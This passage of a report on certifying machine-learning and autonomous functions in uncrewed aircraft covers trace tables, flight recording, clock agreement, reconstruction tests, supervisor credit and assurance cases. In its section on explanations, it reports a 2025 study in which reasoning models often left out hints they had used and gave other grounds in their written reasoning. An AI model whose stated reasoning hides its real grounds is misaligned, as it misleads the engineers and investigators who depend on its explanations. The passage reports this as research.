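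The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, which individually mean little to a person. Valentin and colleagues mathematically rewrote each description as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary of 512. Their images came from two simulators and two satellite sources, which differ in colour, haze and lighting. They classed a pattern as *content*, such as a runway edge, if it behaved the same way across all four sources, and as *style* if it didn't.

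The network's last layer, which turns the descriptions into positions, put almost all its weight on content. This gives an assessor better evidence than a test score alone, because the network could have scored well by exploiting quirks of the simulators. Valentin and colleagues present the result as a necessary condition for trusting the network, not a full explanation of its decisions.

However, the sorting rule wrongly classes an irrelevant cue as content if the cue appears in all four sources. For example, if most of the runways had a taxiway on the same side, the network could rely on the taxiway and still pass. All four sources also supplied generated images, so the result does not yet extend to camera images from real approaches.

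They also built a check that discards the network's answer when too few of the expected patterns appear, even if the aircraft is inside its design domain. The check uses only 34 of the 512 patterns. Given one suitable and one unsuitable image, it scores the suitable one higher 96% of the time. They measured this on an artificial data set. This ranking score does not measure how many good approaches the check would interrupt, which a manufacturer would have to measure before installing it.

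### The joint standard, still in draft

The industry's main attempt to turn these ideas into an agreed process is a document numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee's first publication was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which reviews where existing standards fall short.

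The committee's 2025 presentation describes the seventh draft, which treats one or more models and the processing of their data as a single *machine learning constituent*. Conventional standards apply down to the constituent's boundary, and learning assurance applies inside it. Engineers can therefore trace aircraft functions to the constituent's requirements in the usual way, and an assessor knows exactly where this tracing stops.

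The standard's first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stay fixed in service. Like EASA's Issue 02, it will go no higher than development assurance level C, the level usually assigned when a failure would be classed as major. If the cargo company's detector missed an occupied van, people could die, so the company could not use the standard to justify relying on the detector alone and would need a conventional safeguard. Proposed Issue 03 might relax EASA's limit slightly. According to the essay, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for a level one step lower, though never where its failure would be catastrophic.

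The first issue also excludes human factors, so compliance would not show that a supervisor understands what the detector can and cannot do.

The presentation describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that safety is the same as performance at agreed thresholds. On that basis, a detector that misses one vehicle in 1,000 is "correct" if its requirement allows that rate. The safety argument then depends on who chose the figure and whether the tests were large enough to check it.

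Publication of the standard is late. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. The title has also changed: EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a "process standard" for development and certification approval, whereas the current title uses the word "considerations". EASA's binding rules are also incomplete. The agency made its first proposal in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

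### A trace table for the cargo fleet's detector

Suppose the manufacturer of the cargo aeroplanes has written five requirements for its landing-site detector. During trials, its engineers recorded all six behaviours they observed in the detector.

| Requirement | Training data | Formal test | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the site as blocked if a vehicle is on it | Set 3, version 7 | 2,000 unseen images | Reports vehicles |
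| Report the site as blocked if a building is on it | Set 3, version 7 | 1,500 unseen images | Reports buildings |
| Report the site as blocked if it is flooded | Set 5, version 1 | 400 unseen images | Reports floods |
| Report "unsure" if the lens is dirty | Set 4, version 2 | None | Reports "unsure" with a dirty lens |
| Give a verdict above 450 metres | Not applicable | Timed simulated approaches | Gives a verdict by 500 metres |
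| None | Unknown | None | Reports empty fields with fresh tyre tracks as blocked |

An assessor can summarise the table with two measures of coverage:

$$C_R = \frac{\text{requirements with a test}}{\text{all requirements}} = \frac{4}{5} = 80\%$$

$$C_B = \frac{\text{behaviours with a parent requirement}}{\text{all observed behaviours}} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 83\%$$

Both gaps are useful to find. The manufacturer has not formally tested the dirty-lens requirement, and the detector responds to tyre tracks for no documented reason.

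The manufacturer could close both gaps in a week. It could test the detector with dirty lenses, then add and test a sixth requirement, to report sites with fresh tyre tracks as blocked, on the grounds that tracks suggest traffic. All six requirements would then have tests and all six behaviours would trace to a requirement, so both measures would be 100%.

The detector has not changed, and it may not recognise vehicles at all. If nearly every vehicle in the training and test images had driven across soft ground, the detector could pass the vehicle test by looking for tracks. On frozen ground, it would then report a field as clear when a lorry was parked in the middle. The table links the vehicle requirement to a test and to a behaviour, but the detector would meet that requirement only when there are tracks. The new requirement makes this harder to notice, because responding to tracks was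 a warning sign and is now an approved function. EASA's guidance offers some protection, because the tyre-track requirement is a derived one and the safety assessors should therefore see it. A good assessor would ask why the detector responds to tracks.

The totals in the two fractions are also unreliable. Engineers can list every line of a conventional program, but only those behaviours of a trained model that they notice. If they had never flown over a field with tyre tracks, $C_B$ would have been five out of five from the start, so a manufacturer that looks less carefully gets a better score. Likewise, nobody wrote a requirement about power lines across the site, and the omission does not lower $C_R$.

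A low score on either measure is good evidence of a problem, but a high score shows only that the links are ready for someone to check. As with the detector that looked for high-visibility vests, the manufacturer could check the link by changing one thing, in this case removing only the tracks from 200 test images. If the detector reported 198 of the vehicles before the edit and only 120 afterwards, the link would be wrong. The manufacturer should also make the opposite edit, removing the vehicles and leaving the tracks. An assessor should ask for the two percentages, along with how many links someone has tested this way and how many passed.

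## Recording flights so that decisions can be reconstructed and attributed

Suppose one of the cargo aeroplanes loses engine power, glides to an approved field and hits a lorry parked there. An investigator could learn from the manufacturer's documents which images trained the landing-site detector. But details of the landing itself, such as what the camera captured and whether the supervisor still had a working link, would be available only if the aeroplane and the ground station had recorded them at the time.

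### EASA's objectives for recorded data

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper has six objectives that together describe a usable record:

- EXP-04: the system indicates how confident it is in its output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty.
- EXP-05: it monitors whether its inputs are inside the operational design domain.
- EXP-06: it monitors whether its outputs are within the performance limits.
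- EXP-07: it monitors whether its confidence is high enough.
- EXP-08: the results of these three kinds of monitoring go into the recorded data.
- EXP-09: the applicant provides the means to record and retrieve whatever is necessary to explain, after the flight, how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user.

EXP-05 applies to both the range and the distribution of the inputs. If the detector's limits for image brightness are 10 and 90, an image at 12 is in range. But if most of this winter's images are below 20 and hardly any training images were, the distribution has shifted even if every image is in range, and nobody could detect that shift from the record of one accident.

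EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data. The operator uses it to check that day-to-day flying is safe, much as airlines do with flight data monitoring. The manufacturer uses it to look for unexpected behaviour and for drift in the inputs. Official investigators use it to reconstruct accidents and serious incidents. One recorder may serve all three, but the first two uses need data from many flights in a form that software can process. Investigators need one flight in full detail, and only they need a recorder that survives a crash.

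To comply, EASA also expects applicants to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, and to identify when communication between the system and its user had degraded. That may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. An airborne system needs crashworthy memory that keeps its contents for long periods without power, and some means of finding it. The applicant should also supply tools to convert the data into a readable form. Small drone companies could easily neglect these tools, and without them an intact memory chip is of little use if the company has closed and nobody else understands the data format.

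The guidance on when to record allows recording to stop too early. It says recording should start before or when the AI starts operating, and stop "when or after" it no longer operates. A manufacturer could comply with a recorder that stops as soon as the software hands control to a supervisor. If the aircraft crashed four seconds later, the recording would lack the seconds that matter most for judging whether the supervisor had a chance to prevent the crash. The recorder should therefore run until the aircraft has stopped moving.

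Issue 02 is guidance, but EASA can make guidance a condition of approval. In *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, EASA asked applicants who wanted to use neural networks to comply with every applicable objective in the concept paper's first issue.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that proposed Issue 03 keeps the distinction between explanations for users and the deeper technical view that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. EASA's September 2026 paper also suggests that authorities ask how a company detects drift, incidents and unexpected behaviour in service, and a company cannot detect these without recorded data. The six objectives above use the numbers and wording of Issue 02. The final Issue 03 could change both, so an applicant should state which issue it followed.

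### What to record

The table below shows a possible landing record for the cargo fleet's detector. The last column shows which items Issue 02 already covers and which are proposed here.

| Item | Example | In Issue 02? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | The exact image that the detector processed | Yes |
| Model version and settings | Detector 4.2, threshold 0.5 | Not by name |
| Output and confidence | "Clear", 0.93 | Yes |
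| Design-domain status | Inside, with the sun 11 degrees above the horizon | Yes |
| Alerts as displayed | "Check landing site", on the left screen | Yes, as interaction with the user |
| Human inputs | The supervisor opens the map and selects nothing | Yes, as interaction with the user |
| Authority | The software is landing; the supervisor may choose another site | No |
| Link state | Working, with a delay of 0.7 seconds | Partly, as degraded communication |
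| Time | One clock for the aircraft and the ground | Partly, as the order of events |

The model version matters because an update may have changed the detector's behaviour the week before. The draft European standard *prEN 18229-1*, which covers logging for AI systems in general, has a category for events that may indicate a substantial modification.

The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) supports the authority row. In it, Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong proposes that every handover between an operator, an onboard system and a digital service be a "governed event". When the link fails, the supervisor loses authority over the landing site at once, without anyone pressing a button, so the aircraft has to log that handover automatically. Yi also wants the record to include the alternatives the system considered, which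 for the detector's emergency landing would be the other approved fields within gliding range and their scores.

If the flight record includes the exact image and the model version, engineers can run the frozen detector again on the ground, get the same answer, and then change the image to find out what caused it. A summary such as "field, no vehicles, good light" does not allow this. Ordinary compressed video does not allow it either, because compression changes pixel values slightly and can push a borderline score across the threshold.

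Storing camera images on the aircraft is fairly easy. A two-megapixel colour camera produces about 6 megabytes per uncompressed image. At ten images per second, a five-minute approach takes up 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Transmitting the images is harder, since it would take 40 hours over a link of one megabit per second. The ground station can therefore keep only summaries, and the exact images exist only on the aircraft until it lands. If a fire destroys them, investigators cannot rerun the detector on them.

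### Why the clocks have to agree

Suppose the ground station logs that the supervisor ordered a left turn at 14:02:10.0, and the aircraft, using its own clock, logs the start of a left turn at 14:02:10.4. The command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, so the supervisor appears to have caused the turn. But if the ground clock was half a second slow, the supervisor sent the command at 14:02:10.5, after the software had begun the turn by itself. An investigator unaware of the clock error would wrongly attribute the turn to the supervisor.

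If the two clocks may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, an investigator can be sure which of two events came first only when

$$|t_1 - t_2| > \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

Satellite navigation gives the ground station and the aircraft accurate time, but jamming or a failed receiver can remove it, so it is safer not to rely on timing alone. If the ground station numbers each command, and the aircraft logs that number when it receives the command and again when it carries it out, an investigator can link a turn to the command that caused it even if the clocks disagree.

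### Which aircraft have to carry a recorder

Recorder rules for airliners are old and detailed. The SADC Aviation Safety Organization, which serves southern Africa, has separate rules for flight data, cockpit voices, data-link messages and the interface between the crew and the machine. ICAO's standards for commercial aeroplanes have long used a weight of 5,700 kilograms as a main threshold for flight data recorders. ICAO also requires a recording of what the screens displayed and which switches the crew used, but only for new designs above 27 tonnes. This is the closest existing rule to the rows for alerts and human inputs above.

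Uncrewed aircraft mostly fall outside these rules. ICAO's *Annex 6* now has a Part IV for remotely piloted aircraft, but it covers only those with an airworthiness certificate that fly internationally. Countries apply it through their own rules, as the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji did in *Operation of Aircraft* (2025). ICAO expects to add more standards as the industry develops.

In the United States, the standard rule for small commercial drones does not require a flight recorder. The pilot must report an accident within ten days if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. Most drones must also broadcast their identity and position, but this data does not show why an aircraft made a particular decision. The FAA has commissioned research on this gap, including ASSURE's *A55 Identify Flight Recorder Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)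 Integration* (2024).

In Europe, EASA bars autonomous drones from the low-risk "open" category because that category's checks are not rigorous enough for them. It allows them in the "specific" category, where an authority can set conditions for each operation. Whether such a drone keeps a useful record therefore depends largely on what the authority requires.

The invented cargo aeroplanes would probably weigh about four tonnes fully loaded, which puts them below ICAO's 5,700-kilogram threshold but makes them too heavy for Part 108. They also fall outside Annex 6 Part IV as long as they fly domestically. European rules require a simpler, lightweight recorder in newer turbine aeroplanes of 2,250 kilograms or more in commercial service, but the authorities wrote those rules for aircraft with a pilot aboard. If the recorder stored only speed, height and heading, an investigator could use it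 to answer questions about the glide but none about the lorry.

Regulators should base what an aircraft must record on which tasks its software performs without supervision, not on its weight. A 20-kilogram drone that chooses its own landing sites makes more decisions that investigators would have to explain than a five-tonne aeroplane with a conventional autopilot. Weight should determine only how well the recorder's memory must survive a crash, because heavier aircraft crash harder and do more harm.

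### A reconstruction test

In its guidance, EASA asks for enough information to reconstruct what happened, but gives no way to measure whether a record meets that standard. An applicant could measure this directly by asking people who did not see the flight to reconstruct it from the record. No regulator requires the test and scores proposed below.

1. Evaluators script a set of simulated flights, so they know every decision and handover, who or what made it, and when.
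2. The system records the flights exactly as it would in service.
3. At least two investigators who do not work for the applicant receive only the record and the tools for reading it. Working separately, each lists the decisions and handovers in order and names the decider.
4. The evaluators compare the lists with the script and with each other.

The comparison gives several scores: the share of real decisions that the investigators recovered, the number they listed that never happened, the share with the right decider, and the typical timing error. Agreement between the investigators needs more care, because two people can agree often by chance. Suppose both attribute 80% of decisions to the software and 20% to the supervisor, and agree on 85% of them. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would still have agreed on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction,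 compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the chance agreement $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.53.$$

The investigators agreed 85% of the time, which is only about half of the possible improvement over chance, so they would struggle to agree on who was flying.

Investigators can agree closely and still be wrong. If the ground station logs "command accepted" when it has only sent the command, both investigators will conclude that the aircraft received it. The evaluators therefore need a script to compare the investigators' conclusions with.

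An average recovery rate can also hide the failures that matter. A record from which investigators recover 95% of decisions is inadequate if the missing 5% are all handovers in the last minute before impact. The required rate for handovers near an accident should be 100%, but a small test can't confirm that rate. If investigators recover all 60 handovers in a test, the true miss rate could still be about one in 20, at 95% confidence.

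The evaluators should repeat the test with parts of the record missing. In one run, the investigators would have only the ground station's copy, as if the aircraft had burned. In another, they would have only the aircraft's memory, as if someone had overwritten the ground copy. If the investigators can no longer tell whether the supervisor sent a command, the applicant will know which items to store both on the aircraft and on the ground.

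### When the explanation is not the cause

Yi proposes that aircraft record both the information they receive and their reasons for choosing a course of action. The information is straightforward to store, but the reasons are much harder to record because something has to generate them, and they may be wrong.

EASA mentions several ways of explaining a single output from an image network. One is the *saliency map*, which is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and made the maps again. With some popular methods, the maps hardly changed. Those methods were mostly tracing edges, so they would have outlined a lorry even if the network had never learned to recognise one. Other methods passed the test, so an applicant has to show that it chose one of them.

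Language models raise the same problem in a more persuasive form. Proposed Issue 03 now covers them, according to the essay on it, and a manufacturer might well use one to write alerts or flight summaries. In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and examined the cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer.

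Later in 2025, however, the evaluator METR found that written reasoning was much more informative when a task was too difficult for a model to solve without it. Both findings concern models that newer ones have since replaced, and neither involved aircraft, so a manufacturer would need to test the model it uses. Explanations are even less reliable when a language model describes a separate landing-site detector. Unless someone supplies information about why the detector produced its output, the language model can only guess from the same log that the investigator has.

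People are also unreliable at explaining their own decisions. In an experiment described by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A supervisor who explains a decision after an accident may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

Investigators can check a generated explanation in the same way as a trace link, by removing the highlighted tyre tracks from the recorded image and rerunning the detector. An edited image can look odd enough to change the verdict whatever was removed, so investigators also need to test the removal of random patches of the same size. The explanations are informative if removing the highlighted areas changes 60% of verdicts and removing random patches changes 5%, but they are little better than random selection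 if the figures are 30% and 28%.

An explanation that the supervisor saw belongs in the record even if it was wrong, because it is evidence of what the supervisor had reason to believe. That may be the most important fact about the supervisor's decision. The log should store the explanation with the alerts, not in a field called "cause".

### Complete logs and moral crumple zones

A perfect record of the lorry accident might show that an alert appeared on the supervisor's screen at 14:02:07, that the supervisor pressed "acknowledge" at 14:02:15, and that the aeroplane hit the lorry at 14:02:31 without receiving another command. Most readers would conclude that the supervisor ignored a warning for 16 seconds.

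In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had limited control over. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, but this protects the system and the organisations behind it.

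One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed, but it indicated only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. A log of that light would have supported the same false belief, and an investigator might have concluded that the operators had misused good information. A flight record should therefore store the command and the measured result separately.

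Another reason logs bias investigators towards blaming operators is that they omit design decisions. They record each button press to the millisecond, and an operator who does nothing leaves a conspicuous gap, but they do not record that an engineer decided three years earlier to give the supervisor no command to abort a glide.

One good reply to Elish is that some operators could have prevented the accident. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The board also faulted Uber for weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers. Yet the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver deserved some of the blame, but bore a share of the legal consequences that is hard to reconcile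 with the NTSB's findings.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge. Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents, which cannot show how common the pattern is. The experimental evidence is mixed. Awad and colleagues (2020) described crashes of cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine, and asked people whom they blamed. When only one of the two drivers had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less than the human. The second result fits Elish's argument, and aviation accidents usually involve several contributing mistakes.

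Moving the blame away from operators can also go too far. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine learns behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator can predict, so nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible for it. The cargo company's manufacturer might argue that nobody could have known about the tyre tracks. But even if the error was unpredictable, the decisions to choose and approve a detector with that uncertainty were not. Yi similarly traces accountability from the designer through the manufacturer, operator and regulator to the supervisor.

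The record can help by including what the supervisor was able to do at each moment. For the lorry accident, three additions would change the picture:

| Logged fact | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Commands available from 14:02:07 | "Select another site" was on the menu, but no other site was within gliding range |
| Other alerts | Two more aircraft had alerts between 14:02:05 and 14:02:20 |
| Time left to act | The last height for changing fields had passed at 14:01:50 |

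The alert came 17 seconds too late for the supervisor to act on it usefully. The supervisor may have been careless, but greater care would not have saved the aeroplane, so responsibility for the collision lies with whoever set the alert threshold and approved the distance between fields. If the alert had appeared at 14:01:10 with another field in range, the same record would be evidence against the supervisor. Investigators should have to check whether an operator could still have prevented an accident when alerted before they name the operator's inaction as a cause.

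Knowing how the flight ended can distort that judgement. Baron and Hershey found in 1988 that people tend to rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly. The reconstruction test can measure this effect if half the investigators receive a version in which the aeroplane stops just short of the lorry. If that half finds much less fault with the supervisor than the other half does, the outcome has influenced the investigators' judgements.

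An official safety investigation aims at preventing future accidents, "not at establishing responsibilities of individuals", according to EASA's paper. But employers, insurers and courts will want the same data to assign blame. If supervisors expect their employer to search the recordings for mistakes, they may stop reporting problems. The operator should therefore agree in advance who may use the voice and workstation recordings and for what purposes.

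### The Predator crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the border. Nobody was hurt. Much of what the NTSB could learn from its investigation depended on reconstructing a single handover.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the person operating the camera. During the flight the pilot's console locked up, so the pilot switched control to the other one. That console had a lever that normally controlled the camera's iris but controlled the engine's fuel when the console was flying the aircraft. The checklist told the pilot to match the levers on both consoles before switching. The pilot did not, and the lever was in a position that cut off the fuel.

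The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The pilot shut off the connection, hoping to trigger the drone's lost-link plan. Under that plan the drone would climb and fly a set route, which it could not do without engine power. It was running on its battery and had cut power to electrical equipment, including the transponder that reported its height to controllers. It descended out of radio range and crashed.

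The investigators could establish the central mistake with confidence partly because the pilot admitted in an interview to having skipped the step. Pilots of uncrewed aircraft survive crashes and can be interviewed afterward. But this pilot could not have described the cause during the flight, and a less candid or more confused pilot might never have described it. A record of authority that included the lever positions on both consoles at the moment of transfer would have shown the mismatch without an interview.

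The investigators also found that the consoles had locked up nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the accident, and that nobody had found out why. The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station. But it listed the repeated lock-ups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and the agency's weak oversight as contributing factors. Without the history of lock-ups, investigators could easily have attributed the accident only to the pilot's failure to follow the checklist.

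The pilot could have prevented the crash by matching the levers, and so was not simply a moral crumple zone. Recovering afterwards was much harder, because the station did not make the engine failure obvious. The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, including changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, make warnings of critical faults clearer and rank those warnings by urgency. It also recommended that drone operators record and keep all conversations between pilots, air traffic control and supporting staff, including telephone calls.

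## Assembling and auditing the evidence

When the invented cargo company applies for approval, it has an allocation table, response-time trials, intervention tests, a trace table and the results of a reconstruction test. The authority still needs to know which claim each result supports and what would follow if that result were wrong.

### Building the assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its writers divide one top claim into smaller claims until they reach ones that a test or a document can settle. Engineers often draw the result as a tree. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA, used this structure to combine simulation results with model checking, in which a computer searches a design's possible states for violations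 of a requirement.

The cargo company's top claim might be that named people adequately control its twelve aeroplanes on the approved routes, with at most four per supervisor, and that outsiders can trace what the aeroplanes and the people did. The ordinary safety assessment remains separate.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | | |
| Every task has one owner with a means of affecting it | Allocation table | Engineers may have overlooked a combination of failures |
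| Supervisors respond to alerts in time | Response-time trials | Nobody ran a trial after the sixth hour of a night shift |
| Supervisors notice failures that raise no alert | Intervention tests | Real failures may be subtler than planted ones |
| **Traceability** | | |
| The detector's behaviour traces to requirements, data and tests | Trace table and edited images | Nobody knows how many behaviours remain undiscovered |
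| Outsiders can reconstruct who decided what | Reconstruction test | The test had only 60 handovers |
| Each decision leads to someone able to answer for it | Interviews and signed acceptances | The chief engineer is about to retire |

Applicants should fill in the last column, though they may be tempted to leave it empty. Each doubt should have an owner, a date for resolving it and a restriction that applies until then. For example, the company could limit night shifts to six hours until it has run trials on longer ones.

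People who set out to prove a system safe tend to conclude that it is. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review (2009), found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved. A list of doubts would have made that figure hard to miss, although it would not have stopped the fire.

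### Why control and traceability need separate pass marks

Suppose an assessor grades control and traceability from 0 to 1 and requires an average of 0.7. The cargo company scores 0.5 for control and 0.7 for traceability, so its average is 0.6 and it fails. It could hire more supervisors and pay their salaries every year, or it could buy better recorders, raise traceability to 0.9 and pass. With the recorders, the company would have better records of its accidents, but its supervisors would be no more able to prevent them.

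The authority should therefore set a required level for each property and approve the system only if

$$C \ge C_{\text{req}} \quad\text{and}\quad T \ge T_{\text{req}}.$$

The same goes for the grades within each property, such as the six conditions for control.

Real designs involve trade-offs, but strength in one area doesn't have to excuse failure in another. *HUCAN*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, describes an assessment method for air traffic management that covers ten areas, including safety, human factors, accountability and efficiency. The method is meant to help designers see how a change in one area affects the others and balance conflicting interests. That is sensible when they are choosing between two acceptable versions, but the method also sets a criterion for each area that separates acceptable from unacceptable performance.

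Separate pass marks lead to more mistaken rejections. If each of the two assessments wrongly fails 5% of adequate systems, and the errors are independent, together they wrongly fail almost 10%. An applicant who narrowly fails should be able to run a larger trial, with the old results included in the total.

The two properties also depend on each other after approval. The company can tell whether supervisors are still catching failures only by checking its records, so any claim about control in service is no more reliable than those records.

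### How much credit a supervisor deserves

When a safety analysis relies on a person to catch failures, it gives that person *credit*, which lowers the calculated accident rate. Suppose the automation fails dangerously at a rate of $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ per flight hour, and the supervisor misses one failure in ten ($m = 0.1$). The rate of uncorrected failures is

$$\lambda m = 10^{-5} \times 0.1 = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour.}$$

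This assumes that the supervisor has a chance of noticing every failure. But the landing-site detector may report a blocked field as clear with high confidence, or the screen may freeze on a plausible picture. If a share $u$ of failures is invisible to the supervisor, all of those get through, and the supervisor's skill matters only for the rest:

$$\lambda\,[(1-u)\,m + u] = 10^{-5} \times (0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2) = 2.8 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour.}$$

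With 20% of failures invisible, the supervisor reduces the rate by a factor of 3.6 instead of 10. The formula also helps the company decide what to improve:

| Situation | Uncorrected failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 10% missed, 20% invisible | $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Better training: 5% missed, 20% invisible | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| A perfect supervisor: none missed, 20% invisible | $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
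| Better alerts: 10% missed, 10% invisible | $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Halving the share of invisible failures helps more than making the supervisor perfect. But $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ is still 19 times the limit for a hazardous failure, so the company would also need better automation or an automatic safeguard.

The formula still overstates how much the supervisor improves safety, for two reasons. First, it leaves out harmful interventions. If a supervisor causes one dangerous situation per million flight hours, the first rate in the table rises from 2.8 to 3.8 per million. Second, it treats $m$ as a constant, though a failure that sets off six alarms at once is harder to handle than one that sets off a single alarm.

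According to Alves and colleagues, current safety assurance relies on automated functions handing authority to a human when something goes wrong. The FAA's shortcut of assuming that the crew completes the action amounts to setting both $m$ and $u$ to zero, which removes the failure from the calculation. An applicant who doesn't take that shortcut needs to estimate both numbers.

### What trials can and cannot show

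If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a miss rate of $p$ or more at 95% confidence, the company needs enough trials to make that chance 5% or less:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For a miss rate of one in 1,000, that is about 3,000 trials without a single miss. If the supervisors miss any, the number goes up:

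| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The modest credit in the calculation above is therefore easy to demonstrate, but most companies could not demonstrate a credit of 1,000. Even a company with good supervisors would probably fail the larger test. If their true miss rate were one in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, they would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a miss. With a miss rate of one in 10,000, the chance would be 74%.

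The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but the same people take part repeatedly. Suppose one supervisor in 30 misses 3% of failures and the others never miss any, which makes the average miss rate exactly one in 1,000. If the company tests 15 supervisors 200 times each, there is a 60% chance that none of them is a supervisor who misses failures. The trials would then show no misses, and the company would wrongly conclude that the rate was below one in 1,000. It would learn more from testing 100 people 30 times each.

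Simulation without people is much cheaper. A computer can run a million traffic encounters overnight, with realistic sensor ranges and link outages. But the supervisor in those encounters is a formula, so the runs will not settle whether the lognormal or the gamma model is right about rare, slow responses. These simulations are best for finding the encounters in which a few seconds matter, so that the company can use its limited human trials on those. In the toolbox that Lanzi and colleagues put together, simulations with modelled people are likewise suitable from an early stage of design, and trials with real users come later.

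Service data have the advantage of coming from real operations. If the twelve aeroplanes each fly 2,000 hours a year, or 24,000 hours in total, a failure with a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour would occur about once in four years. The company would need 12.5 years without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher. Less serious events are more informative. If supervisors handle 200 real traffic alerts in the first year and respond to all of them in time, the true share of late responses is probably below 1.5%.

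However, a log of alerts contains only the failures that raised one, so the company cannot use it to estimate $u$. It has to search the raw records for failures nobody noticed, for example by having people inspect a random sample of the images that the detector classified as clear. If five out of 1,000 sampled images show a blocked field and none of the five raised an alert, the company has its first evidence about invisible failures.

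### What the auditor checks

An auditor examines whether the evidence supports the claims, and should be free to conclude that it does not. The Nimrod's safety case had an official independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Besides belonging to a separate company, an auditor therefore needs the time and expertise to repeat part of the analysis, and a fee that does not depend on the verdict. EASA suggests that authorities decide early what they can review themselves and what may need independent assessment.

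The auditor also has to judge whether the trials resembled real work. EASA suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and whether the evidence covers edge cases. In Lanzi and colleagues' method, assessors first list everything that can vary, including ordinary sensor errors and reaction times as well as system failures and extreme weather. They then combine these conditions into scenarios that could lead to serious harm. An auditor could use such a list to find what the applicant did not test. If the cargo company tested engine failures and lost links but never both together, the auditor should run that combination.

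For the same reason, the auditor should choose some of the scenarios and keep them secret until the day of the test. Supervisors who have practised the company's twelve standard emergencies will do well in those twelve, but their results may not show how well they would handle an unfamiliar one.

Access to raw records matters because summaries leave things out. Suppose the company reports two misses in 500 trials, or 0.4%. The raw files show that it ran 514 trials and discarded 14 because of "simulator faults". In nine of those, the simulator had worked properly and the supervisor had responded late. The true figure is 11 misses in at least 509 valid trials, or about 2%, roughly five times the reported rate. The company may not have meant to cheat, since people look harder for a technical fault when they dislike a result. Writing the rule for excluding trials before the first trial prevents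 most of these wrongful exclusions.

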